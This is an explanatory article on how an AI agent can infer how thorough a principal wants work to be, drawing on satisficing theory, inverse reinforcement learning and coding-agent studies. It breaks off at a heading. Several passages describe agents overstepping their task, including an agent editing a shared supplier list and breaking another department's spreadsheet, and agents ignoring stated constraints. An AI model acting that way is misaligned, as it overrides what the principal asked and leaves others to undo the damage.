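# Inferring how ambitious a goal is meant to be from a principal's interaction history and stored memory

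## What a target level is and why history bears on it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as web search, email and a file system. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals often name a task without specifying the *target level*, which is the quality, scope or thoroughness they want, so the agent has to estimate it. An agent that has worked for the same principal before may have a record of earlier requests and of how the principal responded to the results, which can help it make that estimate.

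Take a purchasing manager who tells her agent to "compare packaging suppliers". She could want any of these:

- Level 1: half a page that she can take into a meeting.
- Level 2: a checked comparison of the main options.
- Level 3: an exhaustive study of the market.

An agent that knows nothing about her can still guess from how people in general use such words. Suppose the guess is a probability of 0.3 for level 1, 0.5 for level 2 and 0.2 for level 3 (the figures are illustrative). Statisticians call such a starting distribution a prior. The level that an agent would assume on this basis is the default level, here level 2, because it is the most probable. It is also wrong half the time, and the other two choices do worse:

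| What the agent delivers | Chance of too little | Chance of the right amount | Chance of too much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Her words are the same in all three cases, so the agent can't tell them apart by reading "compare" more closely. To do better than 0.5, it needs to know something about her.

### Satisficing

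The idea that people aim for a satisfactory level, rather than the best available result, comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The economics of his day assumed that people can value every possible outcome and choose the action that leads to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed a cruder procedure, in which a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and looks for an action that leads only to satisfactory ones. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and, if offers arrive one at a time, takes the first that is at least that much.

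Simon's word for this, *satisficing*, appeared in print in 1956. In *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since then, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) define it as searching, without optimizing, for an alternative that meets an aspiration level. "Aspiration level" is the older name for the target level.

Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, divides the core of the procedure into steps that a programmer could implement. Options come up one after another, the chooser compares each with the target level, and the search stops at the first option that meets it. She contrasts this with hill-climbing, a family of search methods that accept a change only if it improves on the current state, however slightly. An agent with no target level is roughly like a hill-climber. One more supplier nearly always improves the comparison a little,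 and nothing in the procedure marks when the manager has enough.

A target level also saves a great deal of work. Simon tried a version of his procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking for a clearly won position rather than the best one, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Simon raises the obvious objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are very satisfactory. He answers that the seller may never see the two offers side by side, and that a simple yes-or-no standard can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The second answer applies quite well to the packaging example, since the twentieth supplier in a comparison usually adds less than the fourth.

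Searching takes software little effort, but that doesn't mean it should always deliver the maximum. The research literature doesn't settle in general whether optimizing is better than satisficing. *Satisficing* describes one tradition that deals with risk, where satisficing typically does worse than optimizing, and another that deals with uncertainty, where it can be highly effective. More basically, exceeding the target level can be a drawback in delegated work. The house seller loses nothing when an offer exceeds his level, but a manager with ten minutes before a meeting does lose something when she receives sixty pages.

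Simon's framework allows for this, because he lets a pay-off have several components, each with its own minimum, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets all of them. In these terms, level 1 might require that the main prices be right and that the manager can read the whole thing in two minutes. The exhaustive study gets the prices right but takes too long to read. "Level 1" and "level 3" are shorthand for bundles of requirements like these, and the bundles can't always be ranked on a single scale. For example, someone may want only three suppliers, but want every clause of their contracts checked.

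Setting the level very high brings satisficing back to optimizing, and setting it higher still leaves the search with nowhere to stop. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, use a rule that shows both effects. A learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown pay-offs, and scores each option by

score = (its share of past trials) × (its average result − the target level).

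It then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose two packaging suppliers deliver on time 80% and 60% of the time, and the company splits its orders by this rule:

- With a target of 0.5, both suppliers are good enough and the rule can settle on either.
- A target of 0.7, halfway between the two, leaves only the better supplier above the line, so satisficing and optimizing pick the same one.
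- With a target of 0.9, both scores are negative. Each new order drags its own supplier's score further down, until the neglected supplier looks less bad and gets the next order. Once the averages have settled, the scores balance when the better supplier has three quarters of the orders (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3), and the switching never ends.

An agent that wrongly assumes an exhaustive target may end up in much the same state, with always one more source to check.

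### Level of aspiration

Simon took the phrase "aspiration level" from psychology. The conference paper *Early Development of Experimental Economics* attributes his interest in the concept to the influence of the social psychologist Kurt Lewin. Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears wrote the standard chapter on it, "Level of Aspiration", in 1944.

According to the literature review in Papania's (1953) *The Effects of Failure on Goal-Setting Behavior of Schizophrenic and Normal Subjects*, the concept of a level of aspiration first drew attention through a study in which Dembo gave people insoluble problems and watched them grow angry with themselves. She reasoned that a person's level of aspiration determines whether they count a performance as a success. F. Hoppe, who like Dembo was a student of Lewin's, then defined the level as the degree of difficulty a person chooses to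 attempt when offered tasks of different difficulty.

For example, a marksman who is fairly sure he will hit the fifth ring from the centre is disappointed when he hits the seventh. If he keeps hitting the seventh and eighth rings, he comes to expect no better, and he is then pleased to hit the sixth, which he would have considered a failure at the start of the afternoon.

An agent can't tell from a past output alone whether it satisfied anyone. A two-page supplier comparison in the files may have pleased or disappointed the manager, depending on what she expected. J. D. Frank, another of the researchers whom Papania reviews, measured the difference between a person's last performance and the goal the person sets next, and called it the discrepancy score. An agent that copies the length and depth of its last report assumes a discrepancy of zero, so if that report fell short, the next one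 will too.

The analogy is limited because the marksman sets a goal for his own shooting, while the purchasing manager sets one for someone else's work. Frank thought that several needs shape the goals people set for themselves, including the needs to aim high and to avoid failure. The manager's pride is probably less involved, and her budget and calendar more so. An agent can therefore learn from the psychologists' concept what kind of thing to look for, but much less about where a given principal's level will lie.

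### Direction, permission and stakes

The target level is easily confused with three other things the agent has to work out: what the principal wants done, what the agent may do, and how much harm a mistake would cause. Simon's model helps separate them because it distinguishes the actions open to a chooser, the outcomes that may follow, and the pay-off from each outcome. Simon was not writing about delegation, but the same distinctions apply to it.

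The direction of a task is what the principal wants done, and it determines how outcomes rank. If a manager cares about recyclable materials but the agent ranks suppliers by price, even a thorough comparison won't address what the manager cares about. Once the direction has set the ranking, the target level is how high an outcome must rank to meet the goal.

Permission determines which actions the agent may take. An exhaustive study would be better with supplier quotes, but to get them the agent would have to write to suppliers in the company's name. The manager may want level 3 and still not want her agent to send those emails. The agent can then do as much of the study as public information allows and tell her which prices are missing. It is just as common for an agent to have permission to do more than the target level calls for. For example, a manager who gives her agent a login for an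 expensive market database isn't necessarily asking it to use the database for every comparison.

The stakes are the harm that a mistake would do. Suppose that the meeting is about signing a three-year contract. The manager still wants half a page, but a wrong price on that half page could cost the company a lot of money. This gives the agent good reason to check its few figures twice. It gives the agent no reason to write more pages. Simon's plain satisfactory-or-not scoring hides the point, since a comparison that wastes ten minutes and one that leads to a bad contract both count as unsatisfactory. (People probably do want more thorough work when more hangs on it, so high stakes are some evidence of a high level. They are weak evidence, as the half page shows.)

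The distinction matters when using history because a past episode can be evidence about only one of these. If the manager asked for an exhaustive study last spring and allowed the agent to email suppliers for it, she is more likely to want thorough work again. But her consent to the emails does not carry over, and the episode does not show whether price still matters most to her.

The level is also separate from effort, because it describes the result. Level 2 may take the agent a few minutes if a checked comparison from last month is on file, or far longer in a market where nobody publishes prices.

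### What it costs to miss

Suppose the manager wanted the exhaustive study and the agent gives her half a page. She has to explain what is missing and wait while the agent redoes the work, repeating some of its searches. If she first opens the page in the meeting, there is no time for a second attempt. It is worse if she doesn't notice that anything is missing, because she may assume the three suppliers on the page came from a full search and sign with one of them when a fourth, which the agent never looked at, was cheaper.

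Aiming too high causes problems that are easier to overlook. The agent spends more money on computing time and perhaps on paid data. The manager has more claims to check in sixty pages than in half a page, and she may have to search for the three lines she needed. An agent that can edit files may also change things that nobody asked it to change. It might decide that a proper comparison needs clean data, then merge duplicate entries in the company's supplier list and rename two columns, which breaks another department's spreadsheet. Someone then has to find out what happened and undo it. Even if the agent had permission to edit that list, the manager would have been better off if it had done less.

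An answer that is too short is often easier to fix than one that is too long, since the agent can extend it but cannot give back an hour of reading. The short answer still isn't the safe choice, because with the default probabilities above, half a page is too little seven times in ten.

### Where the evidence comes from

Simon gives a direct reason to expect the past to be informative. In his model, a person's aspiration level at any moment depends on earlier levels and on how far the person attained them. If the purchasing manager's standards formed in something like this way, her earlier requests and their results are part of what produced the level she has today. (The same mechanism moves the level as things go well or badly, so a record can go out of date.)

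Lewin's school had a stricter view of how the past matters. *Field Theory*, an encyclopedia article on Lewin's approach, reports that he insisted on explaining behaviour by the situation at the time. In his view, earlier events matter only because they helped cause that situation. An agent should likewise treat what the manager wanted in March as evidence about what she wants in October. A single phrase in today's message, such as "I need this in five minutes", can outweigh that evidence.

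The interaction history is the record of past requests, outputs and reactions. The requests show what the manager has asked for and how she worded it, and the outputs show what that wording led to. A reaction is anything she does with an output, whether she accepts, edits, cuts, extends, rejects or ignores it. There may also be stored statements of her preferences, such as "one page is plenty for supplier comparisons". She may have had only routine reorders in mind when she said this, so the statement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

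All of this depends on the agent still having the record. A language model does not, on its own, retain anything from one conversation to the next. It works from its training and the text in the current session. Persistent memory is information that the software around the model carries between sessions, as raw transcripts, notes that the agent wrote about the principal, or a profile. In the simplest arrangement, the software saves some text and later includes it in the model's input. So when an agent in October "remembers" how the manager liked her comparison in March, it may be reading one sentence that it wrote in March. If that sentence left out that she was in a hurry that day, the agent has no way of knowing.

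## Reading past requests and finished work

Suppose the agent has more from March than a one-sentence note. It has the manager's request, the comparison it delivered and the messages that followed. The request reads: "Compare packaging suppliers for Thursday's meeting with finance. One page, and check every price." Most of these phrases bear on the target level, some much more than others. A phrase is strong evidence of a level if she would rarely have written it while wanting a different one. By that test the usual signs rank roughly as follows (the ranking rests on reasoning, not on measurement):

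| Sign | Strength | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated standard: "check every price" | Strong | The minimum she accepts on that point | It covers prices, not delivery times or contract terms |
| Follow-up request: "add the Polish suppliers" | Strong for that task | The first result fell short on that point | The result may have given her a new idea |
| Length: "one page" | Strong for scope, weak for care | How much she will read | One page can take days of checking |
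| Audience: "for finance" | Moderate | What her readers will expect | Senior readers may want fewer words and fewer errors |
| Budget: "up to $200 on data" | Moderate | A ceiling on spending | She may set a generous ceiling and hope to spend nothing |
| Deadline: "by Thursday" | Weak | What she could get in the time | She may have wanted more and run out of time |

A deadline offers a second explanation for a modest request. If a principal asked on Tuesday for a one-page comparison for a Thursday meeting, the agent can't tell whether she likes one-page comparisons or had no time for anything longer. The same request made three weeks before the meeting would be much better evidence that she likes them short.

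### How people specify tasks in practice

Principals leave many of these signs out, at least in their first message. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where some developers publish their chat logs along with their code. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They conclude that developers specify tasks gradually rather than upfront. Developers asked for something new in only 5.86% of the messages. They asked for changes to existing or unfinished code in 24.84%, and in 7.21% they redirected the assistant because its output ran but wasn't what they wanted.

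Those shares don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a developer who writes one complete specification and then reports five bugs also produces one new request in six messages. The content of the later messages is better evidence. The researchers read samples from each category and found that corrections often introduced requirements the developer had not mentioned before. Many corrections were very short, such as "Nope, still gray.", and a third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. Opening messages described more of the task and averaged 1,003 characters, against 499 for later ones.

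An agent that looks only at the manager's opening request in the March conversation will therefore miss much of what she asked for. The end of the conversation is a better guide, but the agent still has to work out why she made each follow-up request. Tang and colleagues found that follow-ups came either because the output had diverged from what the developer wanted or because the developer's goals or the surrounding system had changed. The agent should include delivery times next time if the manager wrote "add delivery times" because she had expected them all along, but perhaps not if a colleague had just told her about a late shipment.

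The end of a chat isn't necessarily the end of the task either. Developers in the study tended to carry the same kind of work into the next session, which suggests that they started new chats to clear the accumulated context. (The sample leans towards hobby projects, and two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor. A purchasing manager may well be more explicit, or less.)

Explicit standards can mislead too. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers add features to an unfamiliar application with GitHub Copilot, and classified 380 prompts, partly by whether they contained limits or completion requirements. The four developers who passed many tests and explained their work well were the group most likely to state completion requirements.

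A request that the agent check its work may show who will do the checking, but little about how much checking the person wants. In this sample, the groups that most often asked for such checks spent the least time running tests themselves. One developer asked for verification in 29.5% of prompts and passed 112 of 136 tests, but scored zero for understanding when interviewed about the result. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few to establish a general pattern. The study also fixed the target by not letting anyone move on until a task passed its tests, so it shows how people word a standard but not how high they set it.

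When a request is incomplete, the agent guesses the rest. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 breakdowns that developers had visibly objected to. In 26.95% of these breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44.10% of those misreadings came from an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. One developer asked whether a page could be split into numbered pages. The agent built endless scrolling instead, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

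In 10.20% of the breakdowns, the agent did more than the developer had asked for. There is no category for work that was too thin, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents aim too high more often than too low. The most common failure, at 38.33%, was breaking a constraint the developer had explicitly stated. One agent turned a minimal database change into a full migration workflow. Better inference from history would not have helped in that case, because the developer had already said how much to do.

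The agent's own past drafts are weaker evidence of the intended ambition than the versions the principal kept. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to public logging of their coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites their analysis of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. An agent that infers the intended ambition from everything it has delivered is therefore learning partly from work the principal discarded.

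### What stopping at 80% shows

Finished work seems to avoid the problem of vague wording because it shows where someone stopped. Suppose the manager compiled her own comparisons before she had an agent, and each of the last six covers 80% of the suppliers in its market. The agent has to decide whether she wants 80% coverage.

The standard technique for working back from behaviour to goals is inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a cost function, or equivalently a reward function, under which the observed behaviour is optimal or close to it. To see how this works, let each percentage point of coverage be worth one point to the manager, and let covering a share *q* of the market by hand cost her 4/(1 − *q*) points of effort. Halving the missing part then doubles the cost, which is roughly how searches go when the last few suppliers are hard to find. Now let an agent cut the cost of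 effort to a hundredth:

| Coverage | Value minus effort, by hand | Value minus effort, with the agent | Meets a target of 80%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 56.7 | 69.9 | No |
| 80% | 60.0 | 79.8 | Yes |
| 90% | 50.0 | 89.6 | Yes |
| 98% | −102.0 | 96.0 | Yes |

The best place to stop is 80% coverage by hand and 98% with the agent. If more coverage was too much work before, she should now want nearly all of it. If 80% was enough for her purposes, she should still want 80%. The six old comparisons fit both explanations perfectly.

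Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the first explanation. At an optimal stopping point, a little more coverage is worth exactly the effort it takes, so the value of full coverage must be 4/(1 − 0.8)² = 100 points. The calculation gives a precise number even for a satisficer who never weighed value against effort. Accidents also affect the inferred value. Suppose a trade-fair catalogue had taken one of her comparisons from 78% straight to 83%, and she had stopped there. The same formula would give 4/(1 − 0.83)² ≈ 138, as if she cared over a third more about coverage that week.

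Leaving effort out of the model leads to the opposite mistake. We would then have to conclude that she gets nothing from further coverage, or even dislikes it, because otherwise 80% would not be optimal.

To tell the two explanations apart, the agent needs a case in which the effort was different. Both predict 80% in every comparison like the ones it already has, so sixty of those would leave its probabilities where six did. Suppose one market had a good public directory that cut the effort of searching to a quarter. The effort explanation predicts that she went on to 90% there, while the threshold explanation predicts that she stopped at 80% as usual. Her own words may also settle it, since "that's all I have time for" supports the effort explanation and "that's plenty" supports the threshold explanation.

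The two explanations can also converge over time. Simon noted that aspiration levels shift with success, so a manager who really was satisfied with 80% may start to want more after a few months of getting it easily.

### Focused satisficing

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, drop the assumption that people behave almost optimally. They work on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by watching demonstrations, such as someone landing a simulated spacecraft. They assume that the demonstrator did something acceptable, and define acceptable as

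cost<sub>*w*</sub>(*ξ*) < *ν*.

Here *ξ* is one complete attempt at the task, *w* is the set of weights the person puts on different kinds of cost, and *ν* is the threshold. A person may have several such requirements, some of which apply to only part of an attempt. These requirements may change as the person gains experience or gets tired. The program is not given the weights or the thresholds.

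A common form of inverse reinforcement learning makes the program match the demonstrations on average. Shah and colleagues object that matching the average guarantees nothing about any particular occasion. For instance, if the manager left two prices unchecked in one comparison and six in another, an agent that matches the average leaves four, which may be too many for a comparison that needs as much care as the first.

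Their alternative compares a new attempt with each demonstration, one kind of cost at a time. The result is called the *subdominance*:

subdominance = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max(0, *α<sub>k</sub>* × (*f<sub>k</sub>*(new) − *f<sub>k</sub>*(old)) + 1).

Each *f<sub>k</sub>* measures one cost, with lower values better, and 1/*α<sub>k</sub>* is the margin by which the new attempt has to win. Say that an old comparison missed 20% of suppliers and contained five unchecked prices. The required margins are five percentage points (*α* = 0.2) and two prices (*α* = 0.5). A new draft misses 14% and has four unchecked prices:

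- Missing suppliers contribute 0.2 × (14 − 20) + 1 = −0.2, which counts as 0.
- Unchecked prices contribute 0.5 × (4 − 5) + 1 = 0.5.

The subdominance is 0.5. If the agent checks one more price, the second term falls to 0.5 × (3 − 5) + 1 = 0, and so does the total.

The central theorem is that an attempt with zero subdominance is acceptable to the demonstrator. Zero subdominance means that the new attempt is no worse than the old one on any listed cost. Its total cost is therefore no higher, whatever nonnegative weights the person puts on those costs. The old attempt was below the threshold, so the new one is too.

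The method aims to beat an earlier result that already met the threshold, so the new result meets it too, without the agent having to estimate it. The method can't show how far above the threshold the earlier result was. In the manager's case, with a margin of five points, the agent would aim for 85% coverage, which she should accept under either explanation of her 80%. But if cost had kept her at 80%, she would now be glad to have 13 points more than the agent's target.

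The guarantee also covers only the costs on the list. If length isn't listed, a sixty-page comparison can have a subdominance of zero, and the theorem then implies that it is acceptable to someone who always wrote two pages. If length is listed with a margin of one page, the same document scores 1 × (60 − 2) + 1 = 59. The old result must also have been acceptable. If she took a half page to a meeting only because she had nothing better, improving on it guarantees very little.

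A second theorem covers occasions the program hasn't seen. Suppose the program learns from 20 demonstrations and, for five of them, its behaviour fails to beat the demonstration by the full margin on at least one cost. Under the theorem's assumptions, including that the demonstrations are drawn independently from one population, the behaviour will on average satisfy at least 1 − 5/20 = 75% of further demonstrations.

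The experiments used five simulated control tasks, with 100 deliberately mediocre demonstrations for each. Shah and colleagues measured how often the learned behaviour was guaranteed acceptable, relative to how often one randomly chosen demonstration would meet the standard implied by another. A score of 1 means no better than a random demonstration. The table gives scores for their basic online version and two older methods, behavioural cloning and GAIL. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, while GAIL trains the imitator until a second network can't distinguish it from the demonstrator.

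| Task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Focused satisficing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.19 | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| One-legged hopping | 0.00 | 6.40 | 1.63 |
| Running ("half-cheetah") | 0.00 | 3.99 | 1.93 |
| Two-legged walking | 8.73 | 0.00 | 1.44 |

An older method wins on three of the five tasks, two of them by a wide margin. The advantage of focused satisficing is that it stays above 1 on all five, while every other method drops to zero on at least one.

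The test closest to the manager's situation used spacecraft landings by non-expert human players, who averaged a game score of 173. Only one of the five versions of focused satisficing, the basic online version, beat that average, scoring 193. Another scored 6, and the other three scored below zero, as did every older method. The researchers computed acceptability from measurements such as position and speed, and didn't report asking the players whether they would have accepted the program's landings. The results suggest that beating past work on every relevant measure is a reasonable tactic in simulated control tasks, but they don't show whether it would satisfy people who read reports.

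### What the principal thought she could ask for

A third explanation for the manager's 80% is that she may not have known more was possible. This could also explain her requests. If she thought in March that her agent could only summarise a few websites, she had no reason to ask it for an exhaustive study.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call this a mistake about the choice set, the options a person was actually choosing from. In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it concludes that people like paying more for fewer peanuts in a nicer bag.

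The mistake enters through the formula that such robots use to interpret a choice:

P(choice *c*) = exp(*β r*(*c*)) / Σ<sub>*c*′ in *C*</sub> exp(*β r*(*c*′)),

where *r* is how much the person values an option, *β* is how reliably they pick the best one, and *C* is the choice set. Consider a manager who likes thorough work and values half a page at 1, a checked comparison at 2 and an exhaustive study at 4, with *β* = 1. If she believes that her agent can produce only the first two, she asks for the checked comparison with probability 0.73. An agent that assumes she knew about all three calculates a probability of 0.11. It will treat her request as something a thorough person would rarely make, and conclude that she probably isn't one.

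Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in small grid worlds, where a simulated person demonstrates a route past lava and a robot infers what the person values. They calculated how much reward the robot lost through its wrong assumption about the available routes. When the best route was open to the person and the robot knew it, the average loss was close to zero. When the best route existed only in the robot's version of the choice set, the results depended on how the two sets overlapped:

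- If the robot assumed all of the person's real options plus some extra ones, it lost 0.228 on average.
- If each set contained options that the other lacked, it lost 2.059 on average and 24.7 in the worst case. The person's choice could then be the worst of all the options the robot considered, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set, since that makes the second situation less likely. The advice needs some care here. A manager who underestimates her agent is an example of the first situation, where the assumed set is already too large and the robot still loses something on average. A larger set protects against the worst errors without correcting the tendency to understate what she wants. (The evidence is also thin, with 24 simulated trials for each type of mistake and mostly random choice sets.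 The median loss was zero for every type.)

A more direct remedy is to check what the agent could do when the principal made each request and, as far as possible, what the principal knew about those abilities. If the manager wrote her request before the agent could read contracts, her silence about contract terms is very weak evidence that she doesn't want them checked. The problem is likely to recur as agents improve. Qiao and colleagues collected their data in March 2026 and warned within months that newer tools may already have changed how developers specify work.

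### Inferring deeper goals from computer use

If requests understate what people want, an agent might do better by working out the motives behind them. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer these motives from records such as chat histories and screenshots. A language model writes down plain observations, for example that a student keeps switching between administrative tasks. A reasoning model then looks for groups of observations that repeat or contradict each other, and proposes a motive for each group. It repeats the process on the motives, so each layer is more general than the one below. One observation can belong to several groups. The administrative tasks suggest someone who takes on too much when grouped with a record of extra volunteering, but procrastination when grouped with a list of unfinished urgent work.

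Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings of the resulting statements and of those from an earlier method, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new statements scored much higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). These averages suggest a small loss of accuracy, although the paper says accuracy was not sacrificed. In a second test, 12 people let a system observe their computer use for at least four days and then propose actions on their behalf. Across 140 ratings, proposals based on inferred motives were significantly better at addressing people's underlying needs and just as immediately useful.

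Sapkota and Landay (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, are more cautious about relying on observation alone, because the same action can serve many goals. Their system, Tempo, uses screenshots to build a four-level hierarchy with long-term life goals at the top. Users can correct the hierarchy, and their corrections inform later inferences. In a week-long trial, 14 participants recognised the resulting goals as representative of their own. This is encouraging, but the participants had helped to write those goals, so the result is weaker evidence of how accurate Tempo would have been without their corrections.

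Neither result is about target levels, and days of screenshots are far more intrusive than a file of old requests. Knowing the motive can still help an agent decide what to cover. If the manager's real aim is to persuade a sceptical finance director to change suppliers, the agent has a reason to check the prices he is likely to question. But it still doesn't know how long the comparison should be, because a manager who wants to look well prepared in front of finance might want an exhaustive study or half a page that she knows by heart.

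## Reading reactions to earlier outputs

The manager's reaction to a finished comparison is more direct evidence of her target level than a theory about her motives, because the agent knows how much it gave her. But most reactions give only an upper or a lower bound on that level. In Simon's example, a house seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. A neighbour who sees him accept $16,000 learns that his minimum was no higher than $16,000, but the sale would have looked the same if his minimum had been $9,000.

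Similarly, when a manager accepts a supplier comparison, that suggests it met or exceeded their target level, but doesn't show by how much. Asking for more suggests that it fell short, and cutting material suggests that it went too far.

### Updating on an accepted output

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. The agent takes the probability of each level and multiplies it by the *likelihood* of the reaction, which is the chance that the manager would react this way if that were her level. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

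P(level | reaction) = P(reaction | level) × P(level) / Σ<sub>level′</sub> P(reaction | level′) × P(level′).

Suppose the agent starts from the default probabilities and emails her a level 2 comparison, which she accepts without comment. Suppose also that the chance of her accepting it this way is 0.9 if she wanted level 1 or level 2, and 0.3 if she wanted level 3. These likelihoods are illustrative, as are all those for the manager below.

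| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of accepting without comment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| New probability (product divided by 0.78) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

Level 3 has become much less probable, because someone who wanted an exhaustive study would probably have said so. Levels 1 and 2 have risen in proportion, so level 1 is still 0.6 times as probable as level 2. More acceptances of the same kind can't change that ratio. A hundred of them would nearly eliminate level 3 and leave level 2 at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and level 1 at 0.375. An agent that then concluded "she likes checked comparisons" would be claiming more than it knows, since she might have been just as satisfied with half a page every time.

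(The two likelihoods are equal here because people often put up with a longer answer than they wanted. If they sometimes complained about it, acceptance would also count a little against level 1.)

### Updating on a cut

Next month the agent writes another level 2 comparison, this time in a shared document where it can see her edits. She deletes half of it. Suppose the likelihood of that deletion is 0.6 under level 1, 0.1 under level 2 and 0.05 under level 3. Starting from the probabilities after the first comparison, the agent gets 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01, so level 1 is now by far the most probable. The deletion was six times as likely from a manager who wants half a page (level 1) as from one who wants level 2, so it helped the agent tell the two levels apart, which no number of acceptances could do.

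The two sets of likelihoods differ because the agent saw different things on the two occasions. A manager who wants level 1 can't accept 90% of level 2 comparisons and also cut 60% of them, but the 90% includes comparisons she cut without the agent seeing. After the email, the agent saw only what she wrote back, so if she deleted half of that first comparison in her own copy, the agent still counted it as accepted. The likelihoods therefore have to reflect what the agent could see as well as what she was likely to do.

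Multiplying the evidence this way assumes that both tasks share one target level, which is reasonable for two routine supplier comparisons a month apart but much less so for different kinds of task or for reactions from years ago. It also assumes that the two reactions are independent given her level. If she accepted three comparisons in one frantic week, the agent has closer to one piece of evidence than three.

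### Requests for more

Suppose instead that she answers the first level 2 comparison with "add the Polish suppliers". If people almost never ask for additions unless the work fell short, the likelihoods of this request for the three levels might be 0.02, 0.02 and 0.6, and the probability of level 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.88. But she may have heard of the Polish suppliers only that morning. If something new prompts such a request one time in five, whatever her level, the likelihoods become about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.68, and the probability of level 3 rises only to 0.44.

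*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases in 61 programming tasks, where an automated user makes a rough request and then refines it. Some of the user's messages add requirements, while others report that the agent has not met an existing one. Of the 147 groups of requirements introduced after the opening request, 85 depend on information that was not available earlier, and another 42 follow a direction that earlier requests already supported. The researchers designed these sequences, starting from public feature requests, so the proportions don't measure how often real principals think of something new, but they do suggest that 0.02 is too low.

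The number of corrections is a poor measure of how demanding someone is. Feng and colleagues tested 12 models against the same final requirements, and the average number of corrective messages per task ranged from 1.87 to 4.03 depending on the model. If the manager had to correct last year's agent four times, she may have wanted an ordinary level 2 comparison and had trouble getting it.

A request for more also doesn't mean that the principal is unhappy. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sorts developers' messages into satisfied, unsatisfied and "cannot judge", and its guide counts "Perfect, now can you add comments to that function?" as satisfied. That is a fair reading of the developer's mood, but the request matters more for inferring the target level, because the developer may have wanted comments all along. The labelling guide in *SWE-chat* similarly treats "good, also add unit tests"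 as ordinary progress. An agent that stores only a satisfaction score for each past task will lose the evidence in these follow-up requests.

### What silence can mean

Principals rarely rate what they receive. *UXBench* (2026) examined 400,000 random turns of conversation with AI assistants and found that explicit feedback, such as likes and dislikes, was extremely sparse. Actions were more common but harder to interpret, since someone may share a response because they like it or want to complain about it. One of the benchmark's rules for detecting unspoken displeasure flags users who follow up quickly without fully engaging with the response. In the manager's case, such a follow-up could mean that the comparison was too long, or only that she was in a hurry.

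Suppose she is so busy that she leaves 80% of comparisons unanswered, whatever she thinks of them. The products are then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 again, as it would for any rate of silence that is the same at every level.

An agent that mistakes this silence for approval can become overconfident. Suppose it always delivers half a page and assumes that she would stay silent with probability 0.9 if she wanted level 1, 0.3 if she wanted level 2 and 0.1 if she wanted level 3. Its probability for level 1 rises to 0.61 after one silence and 0.84 after two, even though she may not have opened either file.

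Silence from a principal who has given up on getting more can be more misleading than silence from one in a hurry. If she asked for fuller comparisons last year and got padding, she may now accept a half-page comparison without comment and do the rest herself. The people who wanted the most are the most likely to do this, so their silence is, if anything, evidence of a more ambitious goal.

Even an attentive principal may not correct an agent that always aims low. Half a page may be just enough for her to get by, and it may be the best option she knows of. Freedman and colleagues describe this as a choice-set problem. Because the agent never delivers more, it never finds out that she would have welcomed it. It could occasionally add a line such as "I can also check the contract terms". The line takes seconds to read, and whether she says yes or no, her answer is evidence of how much she wants.

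How much silence reveals also depends on how readily the person objects. A manager who objects to 80% of the comparisons that fall short stays silent about the other 20%. If she is always silent when satisfied, her silence is five times as likely after good work as after poor work. For a manager who objects to 5%, the ratio is only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. There is some evidence that people are consistent in this respect. *SWE-chat* assigned each session a type of user, such as an "expert nitpicker" who makes precise corrections or a "vague requester" who leaves most decisions to the agent. On average, the type that a developer showed most often matched their individual sessions 74.5% of the time. (The measure is generous, because each session helps to determine the type it is compared with.)

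### Polite thanks

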